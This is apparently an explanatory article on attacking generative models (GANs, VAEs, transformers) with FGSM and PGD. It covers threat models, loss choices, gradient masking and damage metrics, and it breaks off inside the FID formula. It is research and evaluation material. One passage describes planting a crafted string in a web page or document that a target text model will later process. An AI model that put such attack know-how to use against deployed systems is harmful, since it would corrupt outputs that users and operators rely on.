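# Adversarial robustness of GANs, VAEs and transformer generators under FGSM and PGD attacks

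## What each generator takes as input, and where an attacker can change it

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that produces data such as images or text. Three widely used families are generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and transformers. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps producing good output when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers usually test it by attacking the model, often with one of two methods that use the gradient. The gradient is a set of derivatives that gives, for every number in the input, the direction in which a small change does the most damage. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Both methods come from work on classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set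 of categories, and their effect is still easiest to see in a classifier.

### An attack on a classifier

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM. The image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and is too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

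Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain that small changes to many inputs add up. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the average size of a weight is m, the sum grows by εmn. The change in the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit ε on each input stays the same. With equal ε and m, an image of 100,000 numbers gives the attacker a hundred times the effect of an image of 1,000. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Training with random noise also helps little. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of ±ε on each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network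 trained without the noise.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel (formally, a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change).

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines white-box access as complete knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker has only inputs and outputs, and may have to compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Definitions of "grey-box" vary. In Guo and colleagues' survey, a grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, while in *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) the attacker has the weights but does not know how the operator preprocesses the image, for example by blurring it.

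### When there is no label to flip

Judging an attack on a generator requires deciding what counts as a bad picture or paragraph, whereas an attack on a classifier can be judged by whether the label changes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of GANs and VAEs, lists several outcomes that an attacker may want: a low-quality output of the intended kind, a particular output chosen in advance, or any output unlike the original. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong output, and untargeted if the attacker wants only to cause damage, such as incoherent text or a spoiled image.

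Only the change to the input has to be small. Ruiz and colleagues cap the change to a photograph and, within that limit, maximize the distance between the generator's outputs for the altered and original photographs. The comparison with the unattacked output matters because generators also make mistakes when no one attacks them. For this reason, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, start from a model that normally reproduces an image of one class as an image of that same class. Their attack succeeds when a slightly altered input yields an output from a class the attacker chose. The attacker can judge the results with a second classifier, or look at them and pick the best. Degradation, the loss of quality or fidelity relative to the unattacked output, is a matter of degree, so two studies with different measures or thresholds may rank the same models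 differently.

### GANs

The original design, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) set out in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, consists of two networks. The generator G turns a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and returns the probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

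E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a training image and E stands for an average. The first term is high when D assigns high probabilities to real images, the second when it assigns low ones to generated images. The training program alternates between the two networks, with one or more updates of D followed by one update of G. The discriminator has no role after training, so in use a GAN is the generator alone. In this basic form it is also deterministic: the same latent vector always gives the same picture.

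An unconditional GAN takes only a latent vector, z, as input, so an attacker has no source image in which to hide a change. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, search for a latent vector that makes the generator produce a picture of something absent from its training data. They also attack class-conditional GANs, which take a class label as a second input. For these, they assume that the operator fixes the label and the attacker controls only z.

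Image-to-image GANs take a photograph and return an altered one. StarGAN, one of the systems that Ruiz and colleagues attack, changes attributes such as hair colour or age in a portrait, and GANimation changes the facial expression. Both also need a conditioning signal, an input that specifies the desired attribute or expression. CycleGAN, which can turn a photograph into an imitation Monet, takes only the photograph as input.

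### VAEs

A VAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image x and returns two lists of numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together define a bell-shaped distribution for each entry of the latent vector. The model then draws the latent vector from that distribution:

z = μ + σξ

where ξ is fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder turns z into an image. During training, one part of the loss penalises differences between that image and x. The other part penalises distributions that stray from a fixed prior, generally a standard Gaussian. As a result, nearby latent vectors tend to decode to similar pictures, and a vector drawn straight from the prior decodes to a plausible new one. Some programs skip the random draw once training is over and hand μ directly to the decoder, which makes the model deterministic.

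A VAE's two uses expose different inputs to an attacker. To reconstruct an image, the model encodes the source image as a latent vector and decodes that vector into a copy. To generate a new image, it needs only the decoder, which takes random numbers as input, as an unconditional GAN does. Kos and colleagues also attack the VAE-GAN, a hybrid whose decoder learns from a discriminator instead of the usual direct comparison with the input.

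### Transformers, and diffusion models

A text transformer, the design behind current chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at one position with a weighted average of information from the positions before it, and the weights depend on the vectors themselves. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, a process called next-token prediction. Since each new token becomes part of the input, a change near the beginning can affect everything that follows.

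The pixel attack does not apply directly to tokens, because they are discrete and cannot be changed by 0.007. An attacker has to replace whole tokens or perturb their embeddings, and an attacker who can only enter text cannot perturb embeddings. Transformers can also generate images. A discrete tokenizer encodes an image as tokens from a fixed codebook, and a decoder turns the transformer's predicted tokens back into pixels. If such a system accepts a source image, the attacker can again perturb continuous pixel values.

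A diffusion model moves random noise step by step towards a natural image, using a neural network to estimate at each step which direction leads to more probable images (Tekalp, 2026, *Image Modeling*). Many of these systems take the steps in the latent space of a VAE, and some use a transformer as the network, so an attack on a diffusion system may be an attack on its VAE or transformer.

### The attacked inputs, and who might change them

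| Generator | What it receives in use | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional GAN | Random latent vector | The latent vector |
| Class-conditional GAN | Latent vector and class label | The latent vector, and the label if users may choose it |
| Image-to-image GAN | Source image, often with a conditioning signal | Pixels of the source image |
| VAE, reconstruction | Source image | Pixels, or the latent vector on its way to the decoder |
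| VAE, new images | Random latent vector | The latent vector |
| Text transformer | Tokens | Tokens; embeddings only with control of the running model |
| Transformer with a discrete tokenizer | Text tokens, a source image or both | Tokens, or pixels before the tokenizer |

For the unconditional GAN, Pasquini and colleagues imagine a website that runs a known generator and lets visitors influence its input. A visitor can submit a crafted latent vector that makes the site display, and perhaps store, an offensive picture. White-box access is plausible because such sites often use published generators or run the model in the visitor's browser. The operator might check whether a submitted vector looks like a random draw, so Pasquini and colleagues add a penalty to their search that keeps the vector's mean, variance and higher moments close to those of genuine noise. The vector does not need to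 be close to any particular original.

In the image-to-image case, the attacker may be the person in the photograph. Ruiz and colleagues propose that people alter their portraits imperceptibly, so that a face-editing GAN produces a visibly broken picture when someone tries to make a deepfake. The person protecting the photograph does not know which attribute the deepfake's maker will select, and a perturbation that ruins the output for one attribute may fail for another.

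An attacker can target a VAE wherever a system stores or sends images as latent vectors, because the decoded image could differ from the one that was encoded. Kos and colleagues develop this scenario. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina (2021) names anomaly detection as another use in which robustness is crucial. A realistic attacker against a text transformer would craft a string using a copy of the model with public weights, then plant it in a web page or document that the target model will later process.

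Besides architecture, these cases differ in how much an attacker can change the input. An attacker who can move a latent vector to any plausible value has far more freedom than one who can change each pixel of a photograph by only a fraction of a percent. If a GAN fails and a VAE does not, but the attacks were applied at different points, the result is weak evidence about which design is more robust.

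### Generators that defend classifiers

The claim that "VAEs are robust" sometimes refers to something else altogether, the use of a generator to protect a classifier. In adversarial purification, a generator processes a possibly tampered image and passes a cleaned version on. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ready-made models: StyleGAN2, a GAN to which they attached an encoder, and NVAE, a VAE. Both use a series of latent vectors, of which the early ones mostly govern the overall content of the picture and the later ones its details. The method encodes the image, draws a fresh set of latent vectors from the prior, and mixes each pair:

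z_i = (1 − α_i) · z_i(encoded) + α_i · z_i(fresh)

A small α_i keeps the encoder's output at that level, and a large one replaces it. The generator then produces an image from the mixture. Because the attacker's budget allows only slight changes, the perturbation should mostly affect the details, and replacing them should remove much of it.

Serez and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks: male or female faces, 100 celebrity identities and four types of car. They gave the attacker white-box access to both the generator and the classifier, and ran two attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the label. They also averaged the gradient over up to 32 random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) so that the defence's randomness would not hide a weakness. On the male-or-female task, adversarial training of the classifier (training it on attacked images) gave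 very strong results, though a third, stronger attack later defeated it. On the other two tasks, a VAE trained specially for purification generally did best, and the ready-made generators were competitive.

All these tests score the classifier's label, not the fidelity of the purified image. In the male/female task, the purified face often looks very different from the input, which is harmless for classification but would be a failure for a VAE meant to reproduce the image. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) finds no demonstrable advantage for defences based on generative models, such as purification, over adversarially trained classifiers. It suggests this is partly because the generative models can themselves be attacked. Guo and colleagues instead describe attacks in which a GAN, an autoencoder or a diffusion model generates the images that mislead a classifier. Those results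 also don't measure how well the generator's own output resists attack.

### Two explanations for the differences

VAEs' robustness is usually attributed to random sampling. The encoder specifies a region of latent space, and training pushes the decoder to return the right picture from anywhere in that region, so a small displacement should do little harm. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) credits the structure of VAEs with higher robustness to changes in the input, but finds that deterministic autoencoders, which make no random draw, are more robust than VAEs in the latent space. Random draws can also make the gradient noisy, which weakens the attack without making the model any less vulnerable. This problem is known as gradient masking, and it is why Serez and colleagues applied averaging.

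Unstable training is the explanation given for the fragility of GANs, but that link needs evidence of its own. The argument is that training against a discriminator leaves the generator with an irregular mapping, in which a small change to the input can produce a large change in the output. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues warned that the generator (G) and discriminator (D) must stay in step, because if G trains too long without updates to D, it can collapse and map too many latent vectors to the same image. Their warning concerned the variety of the images, not attacks. A generator that gives the same image for many latent vectors is, if anything, less sensitive to small changes in them.

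## How FGSM and PGD are run against a generator

FGSM and PGD both approximate the change to an input, within a budget ε, that maximizes some loss. For a classifier, the loss measures how badly the model does on the correct label. A generator has no correct label, so the attacker has to choose another loss. With the most natural choice, FGSM cannot take its single step.

### FGSM: one step

Let L(x) be the loss for an image x, and let g be its gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel. For a small change η, a straight-line approximation gives

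L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker set every ηᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, and the choice for one pixel does not restrict the others. The sum is therefore largest when each term is as large as it can be: ηᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive, and ηᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This is the FGSM formula of Goodfellow and colleagues:

η = ε · sign(g)

Under this approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of η (the ℓ2 norm), the same argument gives η = εg/‖g‖₂, and pixels with larger derivatives change more. Either way, the attacker needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute g.

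FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted pixels and turns the sum into a probability, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. This is because the loss always rises as the weighted sum moves toward the wrong class, and FGSM moves the sum as far as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

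### PGD: many steps

In a deeper network the gradient changes as the image changes, so it makes sense to take a short step and then recompute the gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as a crude one-step attempt to maximize the loss and PGD as a stronger, multi-step one.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation, with each pixel's change anywhere between −ε and ε.
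2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current attacked image.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Clip: if a pixel has left the valid range, such as 0 to 1, bring it back to the end of that range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
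7. Restart from a new random point, and at the end keep the perturbation with the highest loss from any run.

Steps 2 to 4 are often written as one line, where Π stands for the projection and gₜ for the gradient at step t:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

The step size and number of steps should match the budget ε, so that the search can cross each pixel's allowed range, which is 2ε wide. Otherwise, the search may end because it ran out of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of PGD on small image classifiers, uses three restarts and 20 steps of 0.25ε, so a pixel can cross its range in eight steps. Ruiz and colleagues attack image-to-image GANs with ε = 0.05 and 20 steps of 0.01, so a pixel can cross its range in ten. They also use iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which is the same procedure without the random start.

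### A loss for generators

To attack a generator G, Ruiz and colleagues replace the classifier's loss with

L(G(x + η), r)

where r is a reference output and L is a distance between two outputs, for example the sum of squared pixel differences. Guo and colleagues give a similar formula for any differentiable model, with the clean output as the reference. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout, and only η changes.

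In a targeted attack, r is the output the attacker wants, and each step moves against the gradient to reduce the distance. In an untargeted attack, r is the clean output G(x), and each step follows the gradient to increase the distance. The same steps apply to an unconditional GAN, with a latent vector z in place of x, and to a latent attack on a VAE, with the encoder's output in place of the generator's.

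With squared distance, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to η as

2Jᵀ(G(x + η) − r)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel, evaluated at x + η. The bracketed term is the difference between the current output and the reference. Multiplying it by Jᵀ (the transpose of J) converts that difference into a direction for moving the input.

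### Why an untargeted attack cannot start at the clean image

If r = G(x) and η = 0, the bracket is G(x) − G(x), which is zero. The gradient is therefore exactly zero for every differentiable generator, however fragile. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged. I-FGSM fails too, because it computes the same zero gradient at every step and never moves. The reason is simple enough: at the clean image the damage is at its minimum, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. (With the plain Euclidean distance, without the square, the gradient does not exist at that point.)

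Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, met the same problem with classifiers when they compared a model's predictions for an altered image with its own predictions for the clean one. What matters near the clean image is the curvature. For a generator with squared distance, the damage from a small η is approximately

ηᵀJᵀJη

so doubling the perturbation quadruples the damage. Miyato and colleagues begin with a random direction, move a tiny distance along it (10⁻⁶ in their experiments) and compute the gradient there. Multiplying a vector by the curvature matrix stretches it most along the direction of greatest curvature, and the gradient at the offset point is approximately such a product. Repeating the calculation, each time from a point along the previous gradient, brings the direction closer to the most damaging one. This is the power method from linear algebra.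 Miyato and colleagues found one repetition sufficient for their purpose, which was to train classifiers.

PGD avoids the problem by starting from a random point near the clean image. FGSM needs either a small random offset before its single step or a reference other than G(x). Ruiz and colleagues also tried moving the output away from the source photograph x, which works from the clean image as long as the generator alters the photograph. On StarGAN, with many steps, this did nearly as much damage as moving away from G(x), and it saves one run of the generator. They also report substantial damage from one-step FGSM with G(x) as the reference. Under their formula, a step from the clean image would do no damage, so their program presumably started slightly off it. If an experiment finds that FGSM does no damage to a generator, the first thing to check is the starting point.

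### A worked example with two pixels

Take a generator with two input pixels and two output pixels that simply multiplies its input by a matrix, G(x) = Wx, with

W = [[3, 1], [1, −2]]

If the attacker changes the input pixels by a and b, the outputs change by 3a + b and a − 2b, whatever the original image was. The squared distance from the clean output is

(3a + b)² + (a − 2b)² = 10a² + 2ab + 5b²

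and its gradient is (20a + 2b, 2a + 10b). Both entries are zero at a = b = 0, as they must be.

The budget limits (a, b) to a square with corners at (±ε, ±ε). The damage curves upwards in every direction, so its maximum lies at a corner. At (ε, ε) the damage is 10ε² + 2ε² + 5ε² = 17ε², and at (ε, −ε) it is 10ε² − 2ε² + 5ε² = 13ε². The opposite corners give the same values.

Suppose PGD takes steps of 0.1ε from a random start at (0.5, −0.05)ε. The gradient there is (9.9, 0.5)ε. Both entries are positive, so PGD raises both pixels and after 11 steps reaches (ε, ε), which gives the maximum damage of 17ε². From a start at (0.5, −0.2)ε, the gradient is (9.6, −1)ε, so PGD lowers the second pixel instead and reaches (ε, −ε) after eight steps. The gradient at that corner is (18, −8)ε, so every further step pushes outwards and the projection returns the pixels to the corner. The loss stops rising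 there, although the damage is 24% below the maximum.

PGD can avoid the weaker corners by restarting from a new point. The line b = −a/5 separates the two starting points above. If PGD draws its starts uniformly from the square, 42.5% of them lead to one of the weaker corners, and the chance that three independent starts all do so is about 8%. Miyato and colleagues' repeated gradient also helps. From the second start, a gradient taken along the direction (9.6, −1) is proportional to (190, 9.2), whose signs select the better corner. However, that method searches for the direction that does the most damage per unit of Euclidean length, and with many pixels the signs of that direction need not give the best corner of an ℓ∞ budget.

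A targeted attack can start from η = 0 because its gradient there is not zero. If the target is the clean output plus (4ε, −ε), the gradient at η = 0 is −2(11, 6)ε. One FGSM step against this gradient gives η = (ε, ε), which produces the target output exactly.

An image with n pixel values has 2ⁿ corners, too many to check. How much restarts help depends on how much the loss varies among the points where PGD gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. A generator's squared distance may behave differently from a classifier's loss, as it does in the two-pixel example.

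### Why PGD does more damage than FGSM

In that example, PGD's extra steps gain almost nothing. The signs of the gradient stay the same all the way, so FGSM with a tiny offset lands on practically the same corner that PGD would reach from the same starting point. Real generators are nonlinear, so the signs change along the way.

Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so a gradient is accurate only within the piece where it was computed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces that image classifiers pass through as the input moves along a straight line. The FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear between the original image and the attacked one. FGSM can still succeed when that assumption fails, but its estimate of the damage is less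 reliable along the direction it moves than along a random one.

FGSM can overshoot the most damaging perturbation. Suppose that, for a single pixel, the output changes by the size of the perturbation up to 0.6ε, then returns towards its original value at the same rate. Starting from a tiny offset, FGSM jumps to the edge of the budget, where the output differs from the clean one by only 0.2ε. PGD with steps of 0.1ε reaches the peak at 0.6ε, where the squared distance from the clean output is nine times as large. It then oscillates around the peak, so the attacker should keep the best point visited instead of the last one.

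In Ruiz and colleagues' tests on StarGAN, 20 steps of I-FGSM caused more than four times as much squared error as FGSM. A generator that withstands FGSM may therefore have little resistance to PGD. If one architecture is tested with FGSM and another with PGD, the difference in their results reflects the attacks more than the architectures.

### Converting budgets between pixel scales

The same ε can also stand for different amounts of change. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but programs rescale these numbers before giving them to a network. To express a budget in the original levels, multiply it by 255 and divide by the width of the scale:

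levels = 255ε / (highest value − lowest value)

GAN programs often scale pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so the same ε allows only half the change to the image.

| ε | On a scale from 0 to 1 | On a scale from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6/255 | 1.3/255 |
| 0.031 | 7.9/255 | 4.0/255 |
| 0.05 | 12.8/255 | 6.4/255 |
| 0.1 | 25.5/255 | 12.8/255 |

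The size of Ruiz and colleagues' main budget, 0.05, depends on the pixel scale. They report an average absolute error of more than 1 per pixel on StarGAN, which is impossible if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their scale must be wider. If it runs from −1 to 1, the budget is about 6.4/255, half of what a reader who assumed a 0-to-1 scale would calculate.

Some programs instead subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. A budget on that scale has to be multiplied by the standard deviation to convert it to the 0-to-1 scale. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 0.05 becomes 0.0125, or about 3.2/255. Latent vectors have no pixel scale. If their entries come from a standard Gaussian, ε = 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation.

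Researchers sometimes give different models different budgets on purpose. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) chose a range for each model by searching for values that did damage without being easy to see. The ranges were 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE and 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder. Because the ranges differ, the results can be used to compare attacks on the same model but not to rank NVAE against DiffAE.

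### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD both assume that the gradient shows how to change the input to damage the output, which is not true under gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes masking as a defence that hides a model's gradients, but it also arises unintentionally.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine classifier defences from one 2018 conference whose designers had argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

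Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unreliable gradients, all of which can occur in generators. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative, such as the choice of a codebook entry in a discrete tokenizer. The attacker can run the model normally in the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation of that operation in the backward pass. Stochastic gradients vary with a model's random draws, as in a VAE, and the usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in long chains of computation, where repeated multiplication makes the derivatives too small or too large to use.

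Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found vanishing gradients in autoencoders that had no defence. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by each layer's derivatives in turn. If a layer's weight matrix shrinks some directions almost to nothing (it has near-zero singular values), information about those directions barely reaches the input. Taking the sign of the gradient can conceal this, because an entry of 10⁻¹² produces as large a step as an entry of 1, even though rounding error may have determined the smaller entry's sign.

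Their remedy, GRILL, multiplies the change in the output by the sum of the changes in the intermediate layers:

loss = (output change) × (sum of layer changes)

By the product rule, the gradient of this loss contains the gradients of the early layers, weighted by the change in the output, so it can still guide the attack when the gradient from the output is very small. Both factors are zero at the clean image, so GRILL also begins with a little random noise. Against NVAE, where near-zero singular values are widespread, GRILL increased the distortion of the output by 38% to 57% over existing attacks. Against a β-VAE, whose layers were better conditioned, it performed about as well as the strongest of them. Testing both models with only the older attacks would therefore have overestimated NVAE's robustness by much more than the β-VAE's.

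### Checking that an attack has worked

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds damaging inputs that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget does not make the attack stronger, and an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs. They wrote the list for classifiers, but most of it applies to generators if attacks are measured by damage to the output instead of success rate.

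| Check | What a working attack should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Damage rises, then levels off | Damage is still rising at the last step, or FGSM does more than PGD |
| More restarts | Similar damage from most starts | One start does far more than the rest |
| Larger budget | Damage grows | Damage stays flat or falls |
| Random noise of the same size | Much less damage than the attack | Equal or greater damage |
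| Perturbation computed on another model | No more damage than the white-box attack | More damage |

The check without a budget limit needs adjusting for a generator, which has no fixed point at which an attack has completely succeeded. If the budget covers the entire pixel range, the attacker can replace the source image with any other, so the attack should do at least as much damage as swapping in an unrelated photograph. If it does less, the optimization has failed.

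Levelling off is necessary but does not prove that the attack has found the maximum. The two-pixel attack levelled off at the weaker corner. On NVAE and DiffAE, the older attacks levelled off early because their gradients had shrunk, and GRILL caused considerably more damage. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps to reach convergence, whereas Ruiz and colleagues mostly used 10 or 20. The shape of the loss curve does not measure robustness either. Durgule found that adversarially trained classifiers with similar average curves differed substantially in how often PGD fooled them.

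Faulty attack code can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on image classifiers. They gave each attack the same number of forward and backward passes, recorded the best perturbation it found instead of the last, and scored it across a range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the comparison did better at any budget. APGD, a refined version of PGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

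For classifiers, the common safeguard is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that requires no tuning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robustness than before in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) recommends AutoAttack as a way to meet an older checklist, under which researchers should adapt attacks to the defence, use several different ones and confirm that each has converged. AutoAttack needs a classifier's class scores, so it cannot run directly on a model that returns an image, and researchers testing generators have to apply the checklist by hand. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that many evaluations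 still lack rigour even for classifiers with small perturbation budgets, and that generative models are harder to evaluate because success is harder to define.

Even a sound attack can give misleading results if only the average is reported. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a classifier's average accuracy under attack, at one fixed ε, gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Average damage to a generator's output has the same limitation. If an attack ruins one portrait in ten and leaves the other nine intact, the mean may look like mild damage to all ten, so the results should also include how the damage varies across images.

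## How damage to generated output is measured

An attack on a face-editing GAN can produce a smeared face, a sharp face that belongs to someone else, or the original photograph without the requested edit. A measure that registers one of these failures may miss the others. In *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) list 18 measures used in earlier studies of photo protection and argue that the incompatible choices make results hard to compare across papers. The common measures fall into four kinds: the distance between the clean and attacked outputs, a success rate, the displacement of the latent code, and the quality of a whole set of outputs.

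### Distance between the clean and attacked outputs

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the two outputs, pixel by pixel. The L2 or Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the same squares, though some papers use "L2" for the MSE itself. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the width of the pixel range. A higher PSNR means more similar images, and a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

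MSE and PSNR don't depend on where the error falls in an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. Turning 1% of the pixels from black to white gives the same scores. In a portrait of 256 × 256 pixels, that 1% could be a square patch about 26 pixels wide, enough to cover an eye.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time:

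SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

In the SSIM formula, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c and d are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison at several resolutions. Uniform brightening doesn't change the variances or covariance, so SSIM barely falls. If an attack blots out an eye in a portrait, the score drops sharply in the windows that contain the eye, but averaging over the whole image dilutes the effect. LPIPS, another common measure, compares an image classifier's internal activations for the two images, weighted to match human judgments of similarity.

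An attack tends to look strongest on the measure it optimizes. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) attacks compression networks, which encode and decode an image much as an autoencoder does. Against one network, an attack on squared error lowered PSNR by 16.45 and MS-SSIM by 5.65 (both apparently in decibels), while an attack on MS-SSIM lowered PSNR by only 8.22 but MS-SSIM by 14.11. Reporting only the optimized measure therefore tends to overstate the attack, and a second measure that the attack did not optimize is a useful check.

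An attacked output can be far from the clean output by all of these measures and still be a good picture, such as a sharp, natural portrait of the wrong person.

### Success rates

A success rate is the share of attacks that pass some test, such as moving the output past a distance threshold. Ruiz and colleagues use an L2 threshold of 0.05. If every output of one model moves by 0.049 and every output of another by 0.051, the attack success rates are 0% and 100%, although the damage is nearly the same. A faint blemish and a ruined face also count equally if both exceed the threshold.

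Another way to measure damage is to run a classifier on the output, as in Kos and colleagues' targeted attacks. This detects a perfect picture of the wrong digit but misses a badly smeared 7 that still looks like a 7. The classifier also makes mistakes on clean outputs, so its error rate on those must be reported with the result. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) instead trains a linear classifier on a VAE's latent codes and attacks that classifier. Its "adversarial accuracy" is the share of attacks that fail. This measures the effect on the latent code, which may not decode to a visibly different picture.

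For portraits, a face-recognition network can test whether the output still shows the same person. Baek and colleagues find that identity measures and fidelity measures such as MSE often lead to conflicting conclusions about the same protection method. This can happen because a face may remain recognizable when smeared, or may look clean but show a different person.

### Displacement of the latent code

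A VAE's encoder returns a distribution, so Kuzina measures how far an attack moves that distribution, using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The symmetric version averages it over both directions. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², it comes to

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ²

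The formula therefore measures a shift of the mean relative to the encoder's own spread. The same shift counts for a hundred times as much in a VAE with σ = 0.1 as in one with σ = 1. The formula also leaves out the decoder, which determines whether the shift is visible in the output.

Kuzina's attacks on NVAE, which has many levels of latent variables, show that a larger displacement can come with less visible damage. An attack on the top level alone produced a displacement of 270 and an MS-SSIM of 0.25 between the clean and attacked reconstructions. An attack on the top eight levels produced a displacement of 803, but the MS-SSIM was 0.46, so the picture had changed less. Part of the larger displacement may come from adding up more levels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* calls the quantitative evaluation of latent robustness an open problem.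 Displacement also can't be used to compare VAEs with unconditional GANs, because those GANs have no encoder.

### Scores for a whole set of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a reference set, usually of real photographs. A program passes every image through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and records 2,048 numbers, called features, from a late layer. It then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set. With r for the reference set and g for the generated one,

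FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, each covariance matrix is an ordinary variance, and the second term becomes σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_rσ_g. The formula then reduces to

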